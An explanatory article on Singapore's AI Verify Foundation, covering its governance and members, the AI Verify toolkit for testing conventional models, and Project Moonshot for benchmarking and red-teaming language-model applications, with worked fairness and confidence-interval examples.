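# The AI Verify Foundation: Singapore's open-source AI testing toolkits and Project Moonshot

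## What the AI Verify Foundation is and who runs it

The AI Verify Foundation is a not-for-profit company in Singapore that publishes free software and guidance for testing artificial intelligence systems. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) set it up in June 2023 and owns it. IMDA is the government body that regulates Singapore's telecommunications and media and promotes its digital industry.

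The foundation maintains two toolkits. AI Verify is for conventional models, such as one that scores loan applicants. Its software measures how fair, explainable and robust a model is, and its list of questions under 11 governance principles covers how the organisation manages the model. Project Moonshot is for products built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The foundation also runs the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which introduces companies with a generative AI product to firms that could test it, and it has accredited testing firms since October 2026. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists AI Verify's intended users: companies that want to check their own systems, developers and researchers with new tests to contribute, and firms that sell testing or advice. Use is voluntary. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone copy the code, change it and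 build it into a commercial product.

### Models, applications and kinds of test

A model is the trained component that takes an input and returns an output. An application is the complete product around it, including the developer's instructions, data sources, filters and interface. If a bank's chatbot quotes the wrong fee, the language model may be sound and the fault may lie in an old price list that the bank connected to it. A filter can also catch harmful text that the model produces. A model's score, good or bad, therefore does not carry over to the product, and Moonshot is mainly for testing products.

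A technical test measures how the system performs on data, for example by comparing how often a model approves men and women who would in fact repay. A process check is a question about how the organisation governs the system, and the organisation must support its answer with documents. Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Verify & Testing Ecosystem*, a vendor's guide, gives policies, meeting minutes, audit reports and training records as examples. Process checks can cover matters that software can't measure, such as who is accountable for a bad decision. But they don't require access to the model, so a company could have its paperwork in order and still run a faulty system.

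Language-model applications need their own testing methods because their output is open-ended text. A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs. The foundation gives the example of a true-or-false item that describes nasi lemak, a Malay dish of coconut rice, as an Indian dish served with braised chicken, to which the application should answer "false". Because the questions stay the same, a tester can compare two products, or one product before and after a change. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail, in which the tester switches approaches when one doesn't work. It can find weaknesses that nobody had thought to write a question about, but it is a poor way to estimate how often ordinary users will encounter them.

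The company that built or uses the system can run any of these tests as a self-assessment, or an outside firm can run them. The AI Verify toolkit supports both. Insiders know the system better but have more reason to want a favorable result.

### From pilot to accreditation

IMDA and the Personal Data Protection Commission, Singapore's privacy regulator, released the AI Verify software in May 2022, before the foundation existed. They called it a "minimum viable product", an early version for companies in Singapore and abroad to try and criticise. They had developed it in consultation with companies including DBS Bank, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Singapore Airlines. Human Resources Online reported that more than 50 companies then showed interest, including IBM, Dell, Hitachi and UBS.

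Josephine Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced the foundation at a conference in Singapore on 7 June 2023, and AI Verify's code went onto GitHub the same month. Moonshot followed in May 2024, with contributions from partners including the telecoms company Singtel, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks. In February 2025 the foundation began a pilot scheme to pair companies with outside testers, and the permanent Sandbox succeeded it in July. AI Verify absorbed Veritas, a toolkit for financial institutions, in April 2025.

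The latest step is accrediting private firms that test AI. GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (2026) reported in May that accreditation would start in the third quarter. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, named the first five firms on 14 October, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). When the work began four years earlier, companies used free software to check their own conventional models.

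### Who controls the foundation

The foundation is legally a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders. Members promise to contribute a sum of money if the company closes, and they hold the rights that owners normally hold, such as voting at general meetings. The AI Verify Foundation's *About the Foundation* describes the company as a wholly owned subsidiary of IMDA, so IMDA holds those rights.

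This makes the foundation's use of the word "member" slightly misleading. Well over a hundred organisations call themselves members, but none of the companies among them is a member in the legal sense. According to a footnote in the foundation's membership charter, premier and general members are parties to a contract, and joining gives them none of the rights that the Companies Act 1967 grants to members of a company limited by guarantee.

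Each premier member appoints one representative to the Governing Committee. Each representative has one vote, and together they elect the chair. The chair may appoint other people to the committee, but these appointees cannot vote, nor can observers, guests or the foundation's staff. General members have no vote and are not entitled to a seat.

The committee can make decisions at a meeting only if two-thirds of the premier members' representatives are present. With the nine premier members of late 2026, that means six representatives, and if only six attend, four can carry a decision. An electronic vote without a meeting requires a majority of all the committee's representatives. The chair breaks ties. The charter does not reserve the chair for IMDA or give IMDA a veto, so on paper the other eight members could outvote it on any question, and any six of the nine could amend the charter.

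But the committee's role is limited. Its task is to promote the foundation and to provide "guidance" on strategic direction and membership. The wording on the product roadmap is looser, and could mean either that the committee sets the direction or that it only advises on it. The list of responsibilities does not include the budget, staff or choice of directors. Rajah & Tann's *Singapore Launches the AI Verify Foundation* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, said that premier members "set" the strategic directions. The launch announcement, PR Newswire's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future* (2023), used the verb "guide", which is closer to the charter. A company that pays for premier membership does not gain control of the foundation, but it does get a regular hearing from the people who have it.

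The committee's proceedings are confidential unless the committee decides otherwise. It may hold open community meetings. The charter also provides for a Technical Committee, which the Governing Committee is to form "at an appropriate time".

### How neutral the platform is

One of the foundation's stated aims is to be "a neutral platform for open collaboration and idea-sharing", and there is a decent case that the arrangement serves it. Methods for testing AI are immature, as the foundation concedes, and much of the knowledge about how these systems fail is held by the companies that build and run them, so a government agency working alone would probably write worse tests. Public ownership prevents any vendor from buying the toolkits or quietly shutting them down, and one vote each gives Google no more voting power than Salesforce. I think the licence matters more than either, as in any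 open-source project, because it lets critics read exactly what a test measures and lets dissatisfied users take the code and continue separately.

Several voting members, however, have a commercial interest in the testing. Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sell language models or access to them, and Moonshot helps to test such models. Resaro sells testing and is one of the firms the foundation has accredited. No consumer group or university is a premier member. IMDA also has reason to want a friendly relationship with large technology companies, since promoting the industry is part of its job. None of this is evidence that anyone has distorted a test, but outsiders would have trouble finding out. The proceedings are closed, and the published code wouldn't reveal a test that the committee had persuaded the foundation not to adopt.

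The foundation can reasonably be called neutral among competing vendors, but it is not independent of the government or the industry.

### Who the members are

The foundation launched with seven premier members: IMDA, Aicadium, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. By late 2026 it had nine, as AWS, Dell and Resaro had joined and Aicadium had left.

Aicadium was the AI centre of Temasek, Singapore's state-owned investment company, so two of the original seven votes had ties to the state. Aicadium remains in the foundation as a general member. In IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, issued for the launch, the company said it was "proud to be a premier member". Nearly the same statement now appears in the AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*, without the word "premier". IBM owns Red Hat, so one corporate group appoints two of the nine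 voting representatives.

The foundation had more than 60 general members at its launch, including Adobe, DBS, Meta and SenseTime, according to Human Resources Online. The current number is less certain, because the foundation now publishes its general members' statements without a total. Tech Jack Solutions puts it at over 180. That figure is second-hand but believable, since the statements are in roughly alphabetical order and there are about fifty up to the Business Software Alliance, still in the Bs.

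These members include companies that use AI in their own business, such as the insurer AIA and the manufacturer Bosch, and companies that advise others on it, such as Accenture and BDO. Many others, such as Advai and AgenticAssure.ai, sell AI assurance, and membership is at least partly a way for them to meet customers. The Asia Internet Coalition, which represents technology companies, and A\*STAR, a public research agency, are also members. The members' statements are endorsements written for the foundation's website, so they show who has joined but not whether the tools work. A few are more concrete. For example, Amdocs, a software company, writes that it will build the AI Verify toolkit into the services it sells.

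### The foundation's place in Singapore's AI policy

Singapore has relied on voluntary guidance for AI, and the foundation's tools exist largely to help companies put it into practice. For example, a company that reads a government document about fairness can use the tools to test its own model.

The main documents are the Model AI Governance Frameworks. *U4SSC Case study Singapore*, from the UN telecommunications agency ITU, dates the original framework and the country's National AI Strategy together to 2019 and 2020. A later framework for generative AI has nine dimensions. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* presents that framework's suggestions as initial steps because, it says, no single measure is enough. The newest framework covers AI agents, which use tools and act on a person's behalf to carry out tasks with little supervision. The government launched it in January 2026,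 and an update in May added case studies of organisations using it. Under the framework, humans remain ultimately accountable for what an agent does. IMDA has also issued Starter Kits that turn the general advice into testing steps, one for language-model applications and one for agents.

Several bodies share this work. IMDA issues the testing guidelines and makes agreements with companies. The foundation maintains the software, brings companies together and runs the accreditation scheme. The Singapore AI Safety Institute separately tests and evaluates AI models for safety risks, according to *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026). But IMDA consulted the institute on the Starter Kit for agents, which also draws on what companies learned in the foundation's Sandbox.

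IMDA and the institute handle access to the most advanced models. On 12 June 2026 IMDA signed a memorandum of understanding with Microsoft on joint research, information exchange and a policy framework for what the parties call trusted access to frontier models. TechNode Global reported that IMDA, the institute and Microsoft would explore the framework together, and that the work includes a white paper on what governments and infrastructure operators need and what model providers have to consider. The agreement followed alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic that could find and exploit unknown software flaws on its own. Anthropic had withheld it from the public and given access to a limited group of firms.

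Microsoft was a slightly odd partner for this, since it is not a leading developer of frontier models like Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* (Lee, 2026) reports IMDA's explanation that Microsoft has its own models and offers many others through its cloud service. Microsoft had also signed similar agreements with the British and American government institutes that test AI. It is both a research partner of IMDA and a voting member of the committee that advises IMDA's subsidiary. In October, Anthropic signed an agreement directly with Singapore's digital ministry and pledged technical exchanges to evaluate its models, according to *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety* (Koh, 2026).

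On 14 October 2026, IMDA announced a separate group for cybersecurity, the Frontier AI Resilience and Security Taskforce, with more than 20 leaders and experts from telecommunications, media, cybersecurity and AI. It focuses on how the sector can defend itself against attackers who use AI, rather than on how a company should test an AI product. AsiaOne reported that the taskforce expects to publish practical guidelines in the first half of 2027.

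The voluntary approach may not last in its present form. Lee's *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Teo, by then Minister for Digital Development and Information, said AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's. Early in October the government was studying tougher protections for risky uses, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). On 4 November Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that the government was developing safeguards and standards for agents with industry, regulators and foreign partners (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026). These statements do not commit Singapore to making any of the foundation's tests compulsory.

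## Checking an AI system against the AI Verify framework

A company that uses AI Verify describes its system, answers the process checks, runs the technical tests and produces a report. It then has to decide what to do about the gaps it finds. The framework lists what to check, and the toolkit is software that records the answers and runs the tests. A lender's model for predicting whether applicants will repay a loan is a convenient example because the foundation used a similar one in its sample report.

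### Describing the system

The lender starts by writing down what the model is for, whom it affects and where it is likely to fail. IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* (2025) lists this under safety, along with a plan to halt development or deployment if the risk becomes unacceptable. Under fairness, the lender identifies "sensitive features" such as gender, race or religion, and the groups within each that may be advantaged or disadvantaged. If the lender leaves out age, later tests will not show how the model treats older applicants.

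Users of the toolkit plan the report before they do any testing. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, the layout of the report's pages determines which tests and checks the software requires. Ready-made templates include everything needed for a report under the framework. A company that designs its own report has more choice over what to include, so it could leave out a chart that shows unfavorable results.

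### From a principle to a document

Each of the 11 principles has outcomes, which are the results a company should aim for. Each outcome has one or more processes, which are the steps for achieving it, and each process has a description of the evidence that would show the company has carried it out.

The first outcome under transparency is that users and other affected people receive information about the system's purpose, limits and risks, as far as possible without exposing trade secrets or compromising safety. The first process is to write an in-house policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document. Our lender could satisfy this check with a few pages on when it tells applicants that a model is involved and who explains a refusal to them.

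Having the policy doesn't prove that anyone followed it. Under the same outcome, a separate check requires evidence that the lender told people which factors led to a decision and whether an automated system made the decision partly or completely. Copies of the letters to applicants would be enough.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Complete Process Checklist* explains the three possible answers. "Yes" means the company has implemented the item and has documents to show for it, "No" means it hasn't, and "Not Applicable" means the item is irrelevant to the use. The company can add an explanation to each answer. The software stores all this, but a person has to judge whether the documents are any good.

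### Why there are 85 checks, or 106

*AIVT 2.0 Features*, part of the AI Verify Foundation's toolkit manual, gives the number of criteria as 85, while the foundation's web page *AI Verify Testing Framework* shows 106 checks. The toolkit still has the older checklist for conventional models, which is the same length as the one in the 2023 sample report. Version 2.0 of the toolkit came out in April 2025, before the foundation released the revised framework on 29 May.

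The revised document contains 112 items, five of which are technical tests. Eight items apply only to conventional models and ten only to generative AI, so 104 apply to a generative system. For seven of the 11 principles, the web page lists the same number of items as this set of 104, so it probably shows a version of the generative AI list. The page does not explain the differences on the other four principles.

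| Principle | Subject | Toolkit | 2025 document, generative AI | Web page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | What affected people learn about the system | 8 | 13 | 15 |
| Explainability | What led to an output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reproducibility | Records and consistency that let others repeat a result | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Safety | Preventing harm to people | 9 | 17 | 17 |
| Security | Protection from unauthorised access and disruption | 14 | 14 | 14 |
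| Robustness | Performance on unexpected or hostile input | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Fairness | Avoiding unintended discrimination | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Data governance | Quality, origin and lawful use of data | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Accountability | Who answers for the system | 8 | 16 | 14 |
| Human agency and oversight | People's ability to step in | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Inclusive growth, societal and environmental well-being | Wider effects | 1 | 2 | 6 |
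| **Total** | | **85** | **104** | **106** |

If the web page shows the generative AI list, a lender working from it would miss five fairness items for conventional models, including those on identifying sensitive features and choosing a fairness metric. A lender using the toolkit's 85 items would cover those subjects but miss newer items, such as a plan for retiring the system safely. The full 2025 document is the safer starting point for both conventional and generative AI systems.

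### What the 2025 revision added

Most of the ten items for generative AI concern what the model produces. Companies should label AI-generated content, track its origin, check its facts and citations, look for personal data in it, and prevent the model from generating illegal or dangerous material. They should reassess the risks after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. Two items call for benchmarks and red-teaming with a tool such as Moonshot, one for safety in general and one for harm to particular groups.

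The revision also loosened the check on repeatability. Under the 2023 checklist, a company ran the same input several times to see whether the model gave the same output, and for normally distributed data the difference could be at most 1.96 standard deviations. The new version requires the output to fall within limits that the system's owner accepts. This is sensible for a language model, which may word the same answer differently each time. But the check also applies to conventional models, for which the fixed limit worked reasonably well.

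### Running the technical tests

The toolkit treats the model as a black box, feeding in data and examining the outputs without looking at the model's inner workings. Users following the AI Verify Foundation's quick start guide install the toolkit with Docker, a system for running packaged software, on an Ubuntu machine with more than 16 gigabytes of memory. The lender can run everything on its own computer, so neither the model nor the applicants' records have to leave the company.

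The toolkit supports models that sort cases into two or more categories or predict a number. The AI Verify Foundation's *Standalone model vs Model pipeline* lists six compatible software libraries for uploaded models: scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM, TensorFlow, Keras and PyTorch. The toolkit can also connect through a programming interface to a model built with any library, but only if the data is in tables. For images, the user must upload the model with the code that prepares its input.

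Fairness tests compare how often the model is right or wrong about different groups. They require the true answer for each case, which is hard for lenders to get because they normally find out who repays only among the people they approved. A lender that tests the model only on past borrowers learns nothing about the creditworthy people it turned away.

**Explainability.** The toolkit has three methods for estimating how each feature, such as income, affects the predictions. SHAP divides a prediction among the features using Shapley values, a formula from game theory for dividing a prize among players according to their contributions. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one feature changes, but the average can include unrealistic combinations, such as a tiny income with an enormous loan. Accumulated local effects reduce this problem by adding up the changes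 in the prediction over small intervals of the feature.

To test a model's robustness on images, the software adds blur, noise, rain, fog or other damage and measures the loss of accuracy. For tables, it uses a "boundary attack", which adds enough noise to a record to make the model get it wrong and then reduces the noise for as long as the model stays wrong.

The boundary attack is much less convincing on loan data than on images. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit Summary Report* (2023), the sample report on a credit-risk model, shows accuracy falling from 50% to 26% under attack. But the one altered record it prints has an age of 0, a gender code of about 233,601 and a race code of about 37,768. No real application would look like this, and simple input validation would catch it. The report cautions that the method's inventors designed it for images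 and that it is "not well-tested" on tables. A lender worried about typing errors or unusual applicants would learn more by writing its own test cases.

### A gap of 15 points

Suppose that the lender tests its model on 200 creditworthy applicants from each of two groups, and the model approves 160 in group A and 130 in group B. The true positive rate is the share of creditworthy people whom the model correctly approves:

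- Group A: 160 / 200 = 80%
- Group B: 130 / 200 = 65%

The difference is 15 percentage points. If the lender had selected this metric, the report would show a bar for each group and a "parity" of 0.15, with a note that the ideal is close to zero. (If the model's positive category is "will default", as in many credit models, the same 0.15 appears under the true negative rate instead.)

In the sample report's standard wording, the recommendations depend on whether the lender itself considers the difference "negligible and acceptable". If it does, the report recommends no further action. Otherwise, it recommends looking for bias in the data, reviewing the model's settings and algorithms, or correcting the model's outputs.

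The framework doesn't set a limit either. The company that owns the system chooses the fairness metric, and although one check requires it to monitor "threshold violations", the document gives no threshold. A reasonable argument for this is that a single limit would be arbitrary, since a gap that is tolerable in a model that chooses whom to send an advertisement may be indefensible in one that decides on mortgages. But this also means that two lenders with the same gap can reach opposite conclusions while both using the framework correctly.

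The choice of metric can matter as much as the threshold. If each group also includes 100 applicants who would not repay, and the model wrongly approves 40 of them in group A and 32 in group B, then it approves 200 people in group A, of whom 160 (80%) repay, and 162 in group B, of whom 130 (about 80%) repay. "Positive predictive value parity" compares these two percentages. A lender that selected only this metric would see a chart with almost no gap, even though the model refused 35% of the creditworthy people in group B and 20% in group A.

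The toolkit offers some protection against this. The AI Verify Foundation's *Fairness Metrics Toolbox for Classification* describes a "fairness tree" that helps the user select the metrics most relevant to the use case, and another component that displays all of them. The sample report includes the full set in an annex. The framework also has the company document how it selected its metrics and, where feasible, consult the affected communities about what fairness should mean.

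With 200 people in each group, the estimate also has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. The fairness pages of the sample report don't include a margin of error.

### Reading the report

The 71-page sample report is about a fictional company. Its summary lists all three technical tests as "successfully run", which means only that the software finished them. Of the 85 process checks, the company answered "Yes" to 32, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24. The report has no overall score or pass mark, so a company still gets a finished report if it has implemented well under half of the checklist.

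A report full of honest "No" answers can be more useful than a certificate, at least to someone who reads the details. But readers need to look at the numbers themselves, because the standard text around them can be wrong. The sample's annex repeats the fall in accuracy from 50% to 26%, then states that performance on the two datasets is the same. Its table of definitions also swaps the false positive and false negative rates.

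Readers also need to consider the fairness and accuracy results together, because a model that guessed at random would treat both genders about equally but be useless. The sample model shows only small gaps between the genders, 4 points or less on the two selected metrics, but it is right only half the time.

Gender and race are also among the eight features on the sample's explainability chart. The standard advice there is to consider telling stakeholders which factors matter, or to group the factors into broader categories if disclosure would reveal confidential information. It does not cover whether a lender should use race.

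### Deciding what to do about the gaps

The report lists the unmet items under each principle and describes the possible consequences. The company can then fix the problem, accept the risk or decide that the item doesn't apply. The foundation advises companies to review their reasons periodically, but the software will produce a report even if the company gives none. Under explainability and data governance, the sample report states that the company gave no reason.

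The framework is somewhat stricter than the software here. It calls for a written assessment of the remaining risk and the reasons for tolerating it, and for reviewers who are separate from the people who train and deploy the model. The company should also retest at set intervals, for example every two years, or when something important changes, such as the data or the model.

The lender with the 15-point gap could reduce it by approving more borderline applicants in group B, but some of them may default. The basic fairness test measures the gap without showing how much accuracy the lender would lose by closing it.

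### Veritas for financial firms

Veritas, which the toolkit absorbed in April 2025, covers this trade-off. It came out of work led by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator. AI Verify's *Veritas Toolkit* also lists Resaro, a testing firm with a seat on the foundation's Governing Committee, as a developer.

A lender can use Veritas to calculate the trade-off between performance and fairness and to estimate which variables contribute most to the bias. The lender can then correct for the bias, for example by giving some cases more weight or changing the approval cut-off. The package includes tutorials on credit scoring, marketing loans to existing customers and deciding whether to offer someone insurance.

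Even in Veritas, the specialised financial tool, the company using it sets the fairness threshold. The credit-scoring example uses 80, with sex and marital status as the sensitive features, but a bank could enter another number.

### The American and international crosswalks

A lender that operates abroad may have to answer similar questions under other frameworks. The foundation has helped to publish crosswalks, tables that match items in AI Verify to items in another framework, for two of the best known. The AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Another crosswalk, dated May 2025 (NIST, 2025), covers NIST's profile for generative AI, which suggests actions for governing, mapping, measuring and managing the risks.

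The *AI Verify Testing Framework* sometimes shares its wording with NIST's framework. Outcome 9.11, on weighing the resources needed to manage AI risks alongside alternatives that don't use AI, has the same wording as NIST's item 2.1 under "Manage". An assessment that compares the lender's model with ordinary credit rules would be relevant to both.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches section A.3 of ISO/IEC 42001, on roles, responsibilities and the reporting of concerns, to accountability items 9.1, 9.3 and 9.4 and to an item on organisational matters. These numbers are now out of date. In the 2023 sample report, the three accountability items covered internal governance, access rights and independent oversight, which are items 9.5, 9.6 and 10.1 in the 2025 framework. Items 9.3 and 9.4 now cover suppliers and shutting systems down. A company that used the 2024 table with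 the current framework would collect the wrong documents.

If the reference numbers are right, matching an item in AI Verify to one in another framework saves a company some duplicated work. The company can write one document on who is responsible for the model, file it under both frameworks and see more quickly what is still missing. Matched items cover the same subject, but one may require more than the other, and a match does not certify the company. Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 requires an outside body to audit how the organisation manages AI, whereas a company can complete AI Verify on its own. NIST does not certify companies against its framework.

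### The 2024 critique and later versions

A 2024 scholarly assessment found the toolkit rather limited, with seven test algorithms, 14 active code contributors, a narrow range of supported models and a lack of detailed use cases.

Later versions have dealt with part of this. The foundation's page on PyPI, the main public library of Python software, now lists 11 packages that contain tests (*aiverify-foundation*). Four of them apply different kinds of image damage, so the number of distinct methods is closer to eight. Veritas is a substantial addition for banks and insurers. Its tutorials help with the shortage of examples, but they use sample data and don't describe what a real bank found or changed.

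The toolkit still supports a limited range of models. The foundation's *Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in your organisation?* (2023) describes it as a product for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The current version is for the same broad class of models.

The foundation is still maintaining the code. piwheels' *aiverify-test-engine*, the release record for the toolkit's core component, lists version 2.0.0 on 17 April 2025 and version 2.1.0 on 28 August. By late April 2026 the component had reached version 2.2.1, released about 40 days earlier according to depscope.dev, a site that tracks software packages. Regular releases are a good sign, but a small staff could produce them, so they do not show whether the number of contributors has grown since 2024.

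## Testing a language-model application with Project Moonshot

A bank can use Project Moonshot to test a chatbot that tells customers about overdraft charges. Moonshot sends prompts to the chatbot and scores the replies. The AI Verify toolkit is little help here because it is for models that sort cases or predict numbers. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) gives voluntary guidance on what to test and how to judge the results.

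This work began in 2023 with a catalogue that sorted existing language-model evaluations into five categories, from general capabilities to extreme risks, and a sandbox for trying out tests on generative AI. Resaro, for example, used IMDA's sandbox to test a search assistant for Singapore Airlines. The AI Verify Foundation invited comments on a draft of the Starter Kit until 25 June 2025. More than 60 companies responded, and IMDA released version 1.0 in January 2026.

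### Choosing the risks

The Starter Kit covers five risks. For the bank's chatbot, they would look like this:

- **Hallucination and inaccuracy:** the chatbot quotes the wrong fee or describes an account that doesn't exist.
- **Bias in decision making:** it systematically recommends worse products to one group of customers.
- **Undesirable content:** it produces text that is harmful, illegal or against the bank's policies.
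- **Data leakage:** it reveals sensitive information, such as another customer's balance.
- **Vulnerability to adversarial prompts:** a user gets it to ignore its safeguards.

IMDA advises listing the common uses of the application, checking which risks apply to each, and concentrating on those that could cause legal trouble, damage the company's reputation or harm people. CREX, a startup whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions from invoices and electricity bills, put inaccuracy first because a wrong figure would make its reports worthless. It also chose data leakage, because it handles confidential documents, and manipulation by anyone who wanted a report to show zero emissions. IMDA still suggests a small test for risks that seem minor.

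### Setting a limit before the test

Each organisation sets its own threshold, as with the fairness tests in AI Verify. IMDA advises setting it before the test so that nobody can choose it to fit the results.

Some thresholds should be absolute, and IMDA calls these "hard-gates". For example, the bank should accept no failures on test prompts about terrorism or self-harm. For other risks, it can compare the chatbot with its human staff, a competitor's product, the underlying model or the chatbot's previous version. If the bank has nothing to compare it with, IMDA suggests basing the threshold on a quick trial. This is the weakest option, because a trial shows how well the chatbot already performs, which may not be good enough for customers.

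GovTech, the government's technology agency, has a testing service called Litmus with 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses. Agencies can adjust the threshold, but a single piece of harmful specialised advice requires investigation, whatever the overall score.

IMDA also allows a company to relax its threshold after the test if it documents the evidence for doing so. This is reasonable when the failures are trivial. But a company testing its own product has an incentive to judge them trivial, so anyone relying on the result should ask what the original threshold was.

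Suppose that our bank decides to accept wrong answers to at most 5% of questions about fees, and no disclosures of another customer's data.

### Connecting the chatbot

A connector is the code Moonshot uses to send prompts to a system and receive the replies. A connector endpoint holds the settings for one system. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Quick Start Guide*, these settings include the system's address, its access key and the maximum number of calls per second.

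Moonshot comes with connectors for models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers. The bank has to write its own connector for the chatbot, which the AI Verify Foundation says takes only a few lines of code. Testing the underlying model through a ready-made connector would bypass the bank's price list, instructions and filters.

Moonshot has two versions. The original is mainly for interactive use through a web page, a command line or Python notebooks, although the AI Verify Foundation's *Welcome to Moonshot's Documentation* also points developers to a programming interface for automated pipelines. The later version is designed for these pipelines, which build and check software whenever someone changes it. IMDA distributes it as a Docker image that runs any combination of tests with one command and saves the results in a machine-readable format. Its first tests are for question-and-answer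 applications. The process checks for generative AI are in a separate web application.

The original version is probably easier for a team that wants to try a few tests and look at the answers. A bank that updates its chatbot every week would get more from the later version, because it could run tests as part of every update.

### Selecting or writing the prompts

Moonshot has its own names for the parts of a test. A dataset is a collection of prompts, each with a correct or expected response, called a target. A metric is the method of scoring. A recipe combines one or more datasets with metrics, a grading scale and sometimes a prompt template, which is standard wording put around each prompt. A cookbook is a group of recipes.

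The AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* lists four cookbooks, none of them for bias. The foundation's page also leaves bias out of its list of the Starter Kit's risks.

| Risk | Ready-made tests in Moonshot | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | MMLU, on 57 subjects including law and mathematics | 17,487 |
| | Facts About Singapore | 276 |
| Bias in decision making | None | |
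| Undesirable content | AILuminate, on 12 kinds of harmful content or unqualified advice | 900 |
| | Singapore Safety Questions | 59 |
| | Real Toxicity Prompts | 198,884 |
| Data leakage | AILuminate, on privacy | 100 |
| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | CyberSecEval | 251 |

In January 2026 IMDA was developing five more benchmarks, on facts, law and undesirable content in Singapore or Southeast Asia, for release through Moonshot.

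These tests cover only part of what the bank needs to know. MMLU includes many mathematics questions, but it doesn't test whether the chatbot knows this bank's overdraft fees. The privacy prompts may show whether the chatbot helps people obtain private information in general, but not whether it reveals records from the bank's own database. IMDA describes a similar limitation of public data-leakage benchmarks and recommends that companies write their own tests.

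The bank also needs a custom test for bias. It could compare the chatbot's recommendations across groups of customers, or send the same request twice with only the customer's gender changed. IMDA notes that the bias tests in the AI Verify toolkit can also be used for language-model applications.

For fees, the bank could write questions from its current price list and have staff check the answers. The questions should look like what customers type, with spelling mistakes and vague wording. Some should be outside the chatbot's subject, to check that it declines to answer. The bank writes 200 questions. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one.

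### Scoring the answers

A tester can score multiple-choice questions with a simple rule that checks whether the reply exactly matches the expected letter. Exact matching would work badly on the bank's questions, because "the fee is ten dollars" and "you'll pay $10" are equally correct. Longer answers can also be partly right, so a tester can split them into claims and calculate what share of the claims is correct (precision) and what share of the expected information is included (completeness).

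Moonshot often uses another language model to judge open-ended replies. Its AILuminate tests for undesirable content use Llama-Guard-2-8B, which IMDA says missed fewer unacceptable replies than the alternatives considered. The privacy and CyberSecEval tests use OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both judges date from 2024, but users can substitute others. The standard set-up runs both judges through outside companies' services, so the chatbot's replies leave the bank. Testing with invented customer records would therefore be wise.

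The choice of metric also matters. In an example from the AI Verify Foundation's *Components of Moonshot*, an application writes a fictional story about identity theft when it should have refused, and receives a score of 50% and a grade of C. Because the metric is the refusal rate, an application that refused every request would get a perfect score. The Starter Kit addresses this by separately checking whether the application is still helpful.

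### Running the test

The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* describes a test run in the web version of Moonshot. The user selects the endpoint and a cookbook, enters the access keys for the application and the judge, names the run, chooses how many prompts to send and clicks "Run". Moonshot then gives an overall grade from A to E. The user can download a report and a file with every prompt, reply and evaluation.

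The foundation says that the grades are useful for comparing applications or versions, but that users must decide what is acceptable. An A on 20 prompts is much weaker evidence than an A on 2,000.

### Twelve failures in 200 prompts

Suppose that the chatbot gets 12 of the 200 fee questions wrong. The failure rate is 6%, which is above the bank's limit of 5%, but another 200 questions might have produced eight failures or 16. A confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the underlying rate. For results that are either right or wrong, one good choice is the Wilson interval:

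(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed failure rate, n is the number of prompts, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.06 and n = 200, the interval runs from about 3.5% to 10.2%. The test therefore hasn't shown whether the chatbot meets the limit.

With 120 failures in 2,000 prompts, the rate is still 6%, but the interval narrows to about 5.0% to 7.1%. The lower end is just above 5% before rounding, so the result would be fairly good evidence that the chatbot exceeds the limit.

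The bank should decide in advance how to handle an unclear result. If it wants evidence that the rate is below 5%, the whole interval must be below 5%, which allows no more than three failures in 200. With 50 prompts, the upper end of IMDA's suggested minimum for a narrow topic, even zero failures would not be enough, because the interval would extend to about 7.1%.

Running the same prompts several times shows how much the answers vary, and IMDA recommends it. But repetition adds no new questions, so running 200 prompts ten times is not a substitute for running 2,000 different ones.

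Rare failures take far more prompts to detect. If an application fails on 0.01% of prompts, testers would need about 92,000 prompts per risk to have a 99.99% chance of seeing at least one failure. IMDA says that roughly 10,000 would be enough to detect this failure rate with 99.99% confidence, but this is much too low. On average, 10,000 prompts would produce one failure, and there would be about a 37% chance of seeing none.

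### When a low failure rate misleads

The interval accounts only for chance in the selection of prompts. If the bank's staff wrote 200 tidy questions about the most popular account, the chatbot could do very well on them and badly with real customers.

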